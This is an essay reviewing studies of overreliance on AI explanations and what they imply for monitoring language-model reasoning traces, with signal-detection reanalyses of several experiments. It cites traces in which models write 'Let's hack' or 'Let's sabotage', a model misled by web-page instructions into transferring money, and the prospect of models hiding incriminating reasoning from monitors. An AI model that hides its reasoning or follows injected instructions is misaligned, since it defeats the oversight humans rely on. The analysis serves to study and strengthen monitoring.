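# Do Reasoning Traces Persuade Their Monitors? What Studies of Overreliance on AI Explanations Imply for Human and Model Oversight

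## Explanations, reasoning traces and the two ways a reviewer can change

Designers of AI systems that advise people often have the system give reasons for its recommendations, hoping this will help people tell good advice from bad. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Recent language models write long passages of apparent reasoning before they answer or act, and people and other language models read those passages for errors and signs of misconduct. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the companies that build the most capable models already use this kind of reading to detect misbehaviour. The passages resemble explanations,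 so the effect that Bansal, Wu and colleagues found could weaken this oversight too.

### Terms

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer or action, in which it appears to work the problem out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, argues that this text is worth reading because training puts little pressure on it to look acceptable. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a good final answer and does not directly score the trace. The trace may therefore contain things that training has removed from the model's answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Traces from older models, which reason at length only when a user prompts them to, deserve less trust because training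 selects everything those models write for looking helpful and harmless.

A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed, so it cannot have contributed to the answer. A trace that comes before the answer can also be a justification of this kind, since the model may have computed its answer internally before the trace begins. Korbak and colleagues give a reason why this cannot always be so. In the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through that text. So on hard tasks some of the working must be in the trace, while on easy ones the model may simply tend to write its reasoning out. The trace may be incomplete in either case, and *Chain of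 Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports monitoring failures even on tasks where the model needs the trace to reach its answer.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned researchers not to confuse the two, and in particular not to treat people's ratings of explanations as evidence of faithfulness. A person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it, so the ratings can only measure plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses "persuasiveness" as another word for plausibility, and defines it without regard to whether the model was right.

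Jacovi and Goldberg also invented a case in which an explanation is useful without being faithful. A system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting doesn't reflect how the model decided, but users still do better with it than without it because it looks less plausible when the model is wrong. A faithful trace can also be unhelpful, since one that accurately records a subtle mistake may read just as well as a sound one. To help a reviewer sort right answers from wrong ones, convincing text has to appear more often with the right ones.

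A judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct or good. Developers use judges to score models in training and evaluation. A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's trace, its actions or both to detect misconduct. Korbak and colleagues use the word only for automated systems, but people can do the same work. An action-only monitor sees what the system did or answered but not its reasoning, so it is the natural baseline for testing whether the trace helps.

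Researchers trained models to write rationales some years before monitoring came up as a use for them. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) describes a model that works through algebra problems in text and picks an answer only at the end, in contrast to earlier systems that produced plausible-sounding descriptions of decisions already made. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tried both orders on a task in which the model labels the logical relation between two sentences. Their model that chose a label and then explained it got 84% of labels right, but in a hand-checked sample only 35% of its explanations for correct labels held up. Their best model that explained first and took the label from the explanation alone got 82% of labels right, and 64% of its explanations were correct. (They selected the two models by different criteria, so the comparison is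 rough.)

The idea of monitoring a model's reasoning came later. In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) offered prizes for a dataset of text-adventure games annotated with the game master's thoughts. It hoped to train a model that produced such thoughts as steps toward its story, so that operators could watch them and intervene. It distinguished these from thoughts that explain the story afterwards. In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight" as a research direction.

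### Accepting advice and looking for misconduct

Results from the advice experiments don't apply directly to monitoring, because a monitor has a different job from a person receiving advice. The person decides whether to accept an answer. A judge does too, so for judges the analogy with the advice experiments is close. A monitor tries to find out whether the system has misbehaved. The correctness of the answer is at most a clue to that, because a model can reach a correct answer by cheating, and most wrong answers are ordinary mistakes.

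The text differs too. An explanation attached to advice is nearly always a case for taking it. A trace may include a case for what the system did, but it may also contain an admission. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from the traces of misbehaving models. In another trace they quote, a model misled by instructions on a web page writes that it is transferring money because the website told it to. An action-only monitor would see the transfer but have to guess the reason. Traces can therefore give a monitor evidence against the system that produced them, which a person receiving advice seldom gets from an explanation.

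But the same paper points out that a trace can look benign while the incriminating part of the computation stays in the model's internal activations, and that future models may deliberately obscure their reasoning. Training can also make traces more plausible without anyone intending it. If developers show traces to the people who rate a model's outputs, the traces may sway the ratings used in later training. Even if developers score only the final answers for looking good, the traces may come to look better too, because largely the same weights produce both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the ability to monitor traces as a powerful but fragile new tool for oversight.

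Another difference is that misconduct is rare in ordinary use, whereas researchers running an advice experiment make sure the AI errs often enough for them to study the errors. Korbak and colleagues give no rate for misconduct, and any rate would depend on the system and the setting. But a monitor of everyday traffic will mostly read harmless traces, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of its performance.

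### Measuring the change

A reviewer who accepts more wrong answers after seeing explanations may have changed in either of two ways. The explanations may have made it harder to tell wrong from right. Or the reviewer may tell them apart as well as ever and simply ask for less before accepting anything. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, apply it to model judges. In their notation the two measures are:

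d′ = z(rejection rate of wrong items) − z(rejection rate of correct items)

c = ½ [z(rejection rate of wrong items) + z(rejection rate of correct items)]

Here z is the standard normal quantile, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, measures how well a reader tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of how readily the reader accepts outputs in general. The criterion, c, measures how convincing an output must seem before the reader accepts it, so a reader with a lower c accepts outputs more readily.

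The formulas come from a simple model of the reader. Each output gives the reader an impression of its quality. Correct outputs make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so the impressions of correct and incorrect outputs form two overlapping bell curves. The reader accepts any output whose impression falls above a cutoff. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their width, and c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres. When c = 0, the reader accepts incorrect outputs and rejects correct ones at the same rate. The model assumes that the curves have equal widths. If they don't, moving the cutoff can change d′ a little, so a small change in d′ that accompanies a large change in c may be due to the cutoff alone. A rejection rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite, so analysts have to adjust such rates before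 using the formulas.

Suppose an invented reviewer accepts 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The rejection rates are 20% and 60%, so d′ = 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1, and c = ½ (0.25 − 0.84), or about −0.29. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 90% of correct outputs and 57% of wrong ones. Now d′ = −0.18 + 1.28, which is still about 1.1, but c has fallen to about −0.73. The reviewer is as good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones as before, but much readier to accept both. The table compares this case with two others, also invented, in which explanations change discriminability but barely change the criterion.

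| Reviewer | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% of outputs are correct | Accuracy if 80% are | Accuracy if 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 | 70% | 76% | 79.8% |
| With explanations: readier to accept | 90% | 57% | 1.1 | −0.73 | 66.5% | 80.6% | 89.5% |
| With explanations: worse at telling apart | 71% | 52% | 0.5 | −0.30 | 59.5% | 66.4% | 70.8% |
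| With explanations: better at telling apart | 88% | 28% | 1.8 | −0.30 | 80% | 84.8% | 87.8% |

The accuracy columns show that overall accuracy can improve while more wrong outputs get through. When half the outputs are correct, the readier reviewer misses enough additional errors that accuracy drops from 70% to 66.5%. But accuracy rises from 76% to 80.6% when 80% of outputs are correct, and from about 80% to 89.5% when 99% are. With these numbers, the turning point is at about 63% correct. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer now rejects 99 good ones instead of 198, which raises accuracy far more than letting through about six wrong ones instead of four lowers it. At 99% correct, the readier reviewer is even more accurate than the one in the last row, who has learned to tell the outputs apart, despite letting through twice as many wrong outputs.

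The same arithmetic applies to a monitor, with "misconduct" in place of "wrong" and "flag" in place of "reject". The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad outputs or actions that a monitor lets through, which rises from 40% to 57% in the example. Some developers already use a score that avoids accuracy's problem with rare events. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer measures how easily monitors can read its own model, uses the squared geometric mean of two rates. In the simplest case, this is the share of bad cases a monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases it passes, and it does not depend on how common misconduct is. But both kinds of harmful change lower the score, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which one occurred. It falls from 0.48 to 0.39 for the reviewer who only became more willing to accept outputs, and to 0.34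 for the one who became worse at telling them apart.

Whoever runs a monitor can often move its criterion, for instance by having it raise an alarm at a lower level of suspicion. This may correct a monitor that has only become too ready to accept traces, but no threshold restores lost discriminability. The right criterion depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to discard a flagged response and have the model produce another. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that model monitors frequently flagged benign traces as problematic, and some movement toward acceptance might improve such monitors.

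Traces that admit misconduct complicate the measurement further, because a monitor can benefit from them while being misled by persuasive traces. Suppose a monitor that sees only actions flags 60% of bad actions and 20% of harmless ones, and its operators then let it read the traces. Half of the bad actions come with a trace that contains an admission, and the monitor now flags 95% of those. The other half come with a reassuring trace, and it flags 43% of those. It flags 10% of harmless actions. Overall, it now catches 69% of bad actions, and d′ rises from 1.1 to about 1.8. But if the action-only monitor also caught 60% of the bad actions with reassuring traces, the miss rate for those has risen from 40% to 57%, which the overall figures don't show. If a model's traces never contained admissions, all the bad actions its monitor saw would be of this second kind.

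## Experiments on people advised by an AI that explains itself

### Why earlier studies found that explanations helped

Several studies before 2021 reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these results and found that in every case the AI would have done better without the person. In one study, people tried to tell deceptive hotel reviews from genuine ones. They got 51.1% right on their own and 74.6% with explained advice from an AI, but the AI alone got 87.0%. On a nutrition task, the figures were 46%, 74% and 75%.

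When the AI is this much better than the person, explanations can raise accuracy without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. Suppose people copy the AI's answer on a share p of the hotel reviews, picked without regard to whether the AI is right, and judge the rest themselves. Their accuracy, in per cent, is then

51.1 + p × (87.0 − 51.1)

which comes to 74.6 when p is about 0.65. So people who blindly copied the AI on two reviews out of three would have done as well as the people in the experiment. Any explanation that makes the advice more appealing raises p, and accuracy rises with it. But if the person and the AI are equally accurate, the bracket is zero and p makes no difference. A gain then has to come from choosing well when to copy.

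### An AI about as accurate as the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to that of people working alone. Participants labelled beer reviews and Amazon book reviews as mostly positive or mostly negative, or answered multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In a pilot, unassisted crowd workers labelled 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly, so the researchers picked 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI, a fine-tuned language model, was right 84% of the time. On the 20 LSAT questions, people scored 67% in the pilot and the AI scored 65%. The main experiments involved 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 in each condition.

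Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME, a post-hoc method, had identified as contributing most to the AI's output. One version highlighted only words that favoured the recommended label. Another also highlighted words that favoured the opposite label, in a different colour. An "adaptive" version added these opposing words only for the half of the reviews on which the AI was less confident. In a second adaptive version, a person chose the highlights instead of LIME. The researchers found no automatic method that explained the LSAT answers reasonably well, so one of them shortened the book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences and made up supporting arguments in the same style for the wrong ones.

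This design isolates the effect of the explanation, because the comparison group also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Participants also had reasons to think for themselves. They learned after each question whether they had been right, and on the reviews they could earn a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach just by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

Advice helped on all three tasks. On beer reviews, participants scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The AI scored 84%, so this was complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Participants who also saw highlighting for the recommended label scored 88%, and no type of explanation did significantly better than the recommendation and confidence alone on any task. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than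 automatic ones, although 70% of the participants who saw them on beer reviews rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence. Jacovi and Goldberg warned researchers not to rely on this kind of rating.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, the average stayed flat because explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled because the AI was usually right. It labelled 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly, so a gain of one percentage point on those makes up for a loss of five points on the other 8.

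A beer review has only two possible labels, so participants who did worse when the AI was wrong must have accepted more of its errors. They also accepted more of its correct recommendations, as a lower criterion would predict. But Bansal and colleagues did not calculate d′, and their results do not rule out some change in it.

On the book reviews, by contrast, participants who saw an explanation of the recommended label did 5% better on the AI's errors than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest this is because most people could spot these errors themselves and relied less on the AI after seeing a few. One participant followed the AI for a few rounds but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". About 30% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed for this task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.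 So explanations don't always make people accept more errors, at least when the errors are obvious and people hear about them at once. Someone who reviews an AI's output at work may find out much later, or never, that they let an error through.

Participants who saw the adaptive explanations agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but they were no more accurate overall. Doubting a recommendation is not the same as knowing that it is wrong, and on an LSAT question a participant who rejects the AI's answer still has to choose among the other three. (A judge or monitor doesn't have this last problem, since it only has to reject or flag.)

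### Explanations written by language models

The paragraphs that language models attach to their answers are more like a reasoning trace than highlighted words or two-sentence arguments are. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested such paragraphs in a fact-checking task. The 200 claims, half true and half false, came from a dataset whose contributors had tried to write claims that would fool other people. Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims apiece.

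The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, retrieved by an automatic search. The third instead saw a short explanation of whether the claim was true, which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote with the same ten paragraphs in its prompt. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two texts by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

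On average, the explanations seem to have worked well. Accuracy rose from 59% with the claim alone to 74% with the explanations, about the same as with the Wikipedia passages (73%). Participants who read the explanations took one minute per claim, while those who read the passages took two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied all of them. The average again doesn't show how participants did when the AI was wrong.

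| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

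The last two columns show d′ and c, calculated from the group averages. A participant counts as accepting ChatGPT's verdict if their own judgement matched it. For groups that never saw the verdict, a match is a coincidence, but these groups' figures serve as a baseline.

Participants who had only the explanation got 35% of claims right when ChatGPT was wrong, worse than guessing. But they were not simply copying its answers, because someone who copied blindly often enough to score 87% when ChatGPT was right would have scored only about 16% when it was wrong. When participants did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (about 41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant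 noticed that the explanation sounded "like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

The comparison closest to oversight is between people who had the Wikipedia passages and people who had the passages plus ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. d′ was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.91 and 0.95, but c was lower in the second, at −0.65 rather than −0.35. The second group was therefore readier to agree with ChatGPT but about as good at telling when it was right. Compared with the single explanation, showing arguments for both sides raised c from −0.76 to −0.23 and left d′ where it was, so participants caught more of ChatGPT's errors but rejected more of its correct verdicts. ChatGPT could make a convincing case for a false claim by inventing facts. When asked to support the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, it stated that he does, although he ranks fifth.

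These figures are rough. ChatGPT was wrong on about a fifth of the claims, so each condition has only about 70 judgements of those claims. Also, no group saw the verdict without the explanation, so some of the extra agreement may be due to the verdict alone.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, included that missing comparison in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a made-up model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers did not tell participants how often Theta was right or whether their own answers were correct. Some of Theta's responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links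 to sources, or both. GPT-4o wrote the explanations post hoc. For each question, the researchers told it which answer to defend and asked why that answer was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
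| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The d′ and c columns again come from applying the formulas to the group averages. The d′ values in the first two rows are negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. The wrong answers sounded more plausible to most people than the right ones.

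Explanations lowered c by about 0.25 whether or not participants also had sources, and changed d′ by less than that. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%, which is a small increase by itself because chance alone could easily move the difference between two such groups by three points. But among responses with sources, adding an explanation raised that agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%. In both this experiment and the one by Si and colleagues, people who had evidence to consult accepted more errors when they also got an explanation.

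Sources had nearly the reverse effect. They raised d′ by about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.3 with one, and hardly changed c, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people opened more links. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some links in language models' responses.

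Participants found Theta's explanations about equally convincing whether its answers were right or wrong, which helps explain why the explanations were of so little use for telling the two apart. On a seven-point scale, they rated its justifications 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time without an explanation and 27.6% of the time with one. A reviewer who stops asking questions loses another chance to find the error, and agreement rates don't measure this.

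Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. These three explanations were each under 180 words, yet participants still agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other nine. With only three such explanations, the difference could reflect the particular questions, but it fits what participants told Si and colleagues about how they caught ChatGPT's mistakes.

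### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2022, *In Search of Verifiability*) accept that explanations usually fail to help, but argue that researchers have mostly tested the wrong kind. They say an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than finding a path. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

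Most explanations in the experiments don't help people check the AI's answer. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. According to Fok and Weld, such explanations can mislead people when a sensible-sounding reason reassures them about a wrong answer, or when they notice a bad reason and reject a correct answer. They also allow for intermediate cases. The same highlighting technique can settle a factual question if the highlighted passage comes from a trusted source.

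In support, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They count five as showing that explanations can lead to complementary performance, where the person and the AI together beat either alone, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. On three more tasks, people and the AI achieved this with or without explanations. This evidence is suggestive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. Their reading of the studies is also open to argument, since one of the five is a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues, Weld among them, had listed as a case where the AI would have done better alone.

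Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves, and against the option of simply accepting the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing. They argue that the explanations in many earlier experiments could not do this. For example, reading an explanation of an answer about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

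Across five studies with 731 crowd workers, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilots. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. In an unplanned analysis, it also improved participants' overall accuracy in the large mazes. This looks like a gain in discriminability, because four in five suggestions were right and participants who had only become more sceptical would probably have lost accuracy.

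The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by giving 170 new participants the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right, down", beside the maze. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes. In a further unplanned analysis, the researchers found no difference between written directions and no explanation. To make the explanation easier to use, they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. In a study with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

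Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort needed to check explanations and assigned people to different kinds of explanation, so their results are better evidence for the role of that effort than a comparison across past studies. They show that explanations do not always lead people to accept more errors. But the researchers made sure that every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible mistake and that participants knew what a mistake looked like. They did not test how often these conditions hold in other settings. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and checking the others required looking up facts.

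Fok and Weld also object to calling every acceptance of a wrong answer overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should defer to the AI, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. They would rather judge reliance by how well the person and the AI were each expected to perform. This is a fair point about whether to blame the person, but it matters less for oversight. There, the error gets through even if the reviewer acted sensibly, and a system's good record on ordinary tasks may be weak evidence of whether it is misbehaving now.

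### Whether a long trace makes checking cheaper

None of these experiments used the long reasoning traces of recent models, but comparing the effort of checking a trace with the effort of solving the problem suggests when such a trace should help. Someone who can solve a problem in ten minutes saves no time by following a trace that takes fifteen. If the problem would take them two hours, the same trace could save most of that time, provided that they can check each step and that any error shows up in one of the steps. A mathematical derivation can meet these conditions. The reader only has to check that each line follows from earlier ones and doesn't have to search for the right lines, as the writer did.

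The written directions in the maze study suggest that long reasoning traces may be hard to check. The directions described the same path as the highlighting, but participants had to follow them one at a time and keep track of their place in the maze. A long trace requires similar effort, and it may include attempts that the model abandoned, so the reader also has to work out which parts led to the answer. Participants who got written directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as those who got no explanation, so the extra text did no harm there. It might do more harm in a trace, which, unlike a list of turns, can contain an argument for a wrong answer. If a trace is as tedious to follow as the directions and as fluent as the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested, readers could accept it without checking it.

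Length also weakens the cue that helped people most in the fact-checking experiments, which was contradiction within an explanation. Kim and colleagues expected most readers to be able to notice the contradictions in the study's short explanations, but caution that contradictions may have little effect in a long, complex or technical response. In a trace of many pages, the conflicting statements may be far apart. Better incentives could offset some of this, since participants in the maze studies checked more carefully when a correct answer paid more, but incentives could not give readers knowledge they lack.

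Even a reader who checked every step of a trace would miss some errors. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A highlighted path to one exit may be valid and still not answer the question, because the person would also need to see the shortest path to each of the others. A trace that argues for one plan, diagnosis or design can fail in the same way if the model never considered a better one.

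Fok and Weld point out that even in the original maze task, verification works in only one direction, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. A monitor checking for misconduct faces a similar asymmetry, because an admission in the trace is strong evidence of misconduct but an innocent-looking trace doesn't rule it out. Fok and Weld also consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant as long as the explanation lets a person verify the answer. They limit this claim to decisions about individual answers, where it is reasonable because a sound proof is sound however the model came by it. But a monitor needs to know why the system acted as it did, and an unfaithful trace can mislead it about that even if every statement about the task is correct.

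## Experiments on people reading reasoning traces

### Judging exam answers with and without the trace

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people raw reasoning traces from the language model DeepSeek R1 and asked them whether its answers were right. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates who had learned the basics of these subjects, but most could not solve problems this hard. The researchers wanted people who needed an explanation of the answer and knew enough to follow it.

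Each participant saw eight problems, of which R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Everyone got the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged R1's answer correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Some saw only the answer, and others saw the answer with the full trace. A third group saw a summary of the trace by another model, which is closer to what most commercial products display. A fourth saw a one-sided post-hoc explanation, which the researchers got by giving a different model R1's answer and asking it to explain why that answer was correct. (The fifth group saw arguments for and against the answer, which is a way to counter persuasion.)

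| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |

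Palod and colleagues did not report d′ or c. The last two columns apply the formulas to their acceptance rates.

The paper concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The acceptance rates for traces don't support this. Participants who saw the trace accepted more correct answers than those who saw only the answer, but they accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate, 54.0% against 54.2%. If the trace had only made them more willing to accept answers, they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that readers became somewhat more willing to accept answers and also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

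The paper's introduction also states that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust", meaning the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in the paper's own figures, this share was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the trace. Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only group's poor result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That may explain why the group did badly, but it doesn't support the claim that traces and explanations increased false trust.

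The results for the one-sided explanation fit the paper's conclusion better. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%, close to the increase Kim and colleagues found when they added explanations to answers. Even here, acceptance of correct answers rose by more.

All of these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. If the judgements are treated as independent, the rise of 0.41 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.26 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The fall in c is no more certain. Of the changes from adding the trace, only the increase in acceptance of correct answers would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, and its interval is wide, from about 2 to 28 percentage points. For wrong answers, the interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase as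 large as the one Kim and colleagues found. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements and some people accept answers more readily than others.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare each condition with the two-sided arguments, but not the trace with the answer alone. Dividing one published odds ratio by another gives an indirect comparison. After adjustment for differences between participants and between problems, the odds of accepting a correct answer were about 2.2 times as high with the trace as with the answer alone, while the odds of accepting a wrong answer were the same. This agrees with the raw rates but doesn't make them more certain.

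The readers in this experiment accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without the trace, despite a bonus for accuracy, so they offered little protection against errors. The experiment doesn't establish whether traces persuade people indiscriminately or help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Before seeing R1's answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem themselves. Among those who said they could not, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, it was 47.4% and 61.7%. But people who said they knew the answer immediately were less accurate with the trace (63.6%) than with the answer alone (80.0%). The gains in the first two groups fit the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where an explanation helped most when the task was hard to do unaided. The drop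 among the confident participants may be chance, since the conditions were already small and these subgroups are smaller still. If it is real, it would be a problem for expert review, because reviewers could abandon a correct answer after reading a long argument for a wrong one.

### When readers find the trace helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of traces, 64.0% of summaries and 83.0% of one-sided explanations. The one-sided explanations were rated highest even though they came from a model that had no part in producing R1's answers. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, such ratings are not evidence of faithfulness.

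The ratings also provide the best support for the paper's warning. When readers found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. It is possible to work out the underlying counts from the published percentages:

| Reader's view of the trace | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
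|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Readers who found the trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, whether it was right or wrong. Readers shown a trace told right answers from wrong ones almost only when they were dissatisfied with the trace.

By the same counts, readers called each kind of text helpful more often when the answer was correct, and the gap was largest for traces. They called the trace helpful for 62 of 100 correct answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones, compared with 66 and 62 for the summaries and 84 and 82 for the one-sided explanations. A model asked to defend an answer can apparently do so about equally well whether or not the answer is right, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A trace may reveal more because the model wrote it while looking for the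 answer, so the text can retain difficulties that a summary may remove. But the 11-point gap for traces could also be chance, since each group had only 100 answers.

These figures don't prove that a helpful trace causes people to accept the answer. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who thought the answer was right may have rated the reasoning generously, and those who had found a mistake would call it unhelpful. Either way, reviewers can't assume an answer is correct because they feel they understood the trace.

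Palod and colleagues suspect that traces convince people because they resemble an expert working through a problem. In an example from the paper, R1 checks that a function is symmetric, then solves an integral using a rule that holds only for symmetric functions. Near the end, R1 writes that "we must be cautious", checks the symmetry again and keeps its answer. The second check adds nothing to the argument, though it makes the text look careful. The experiment did not test whether passages like this affect readers.

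### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

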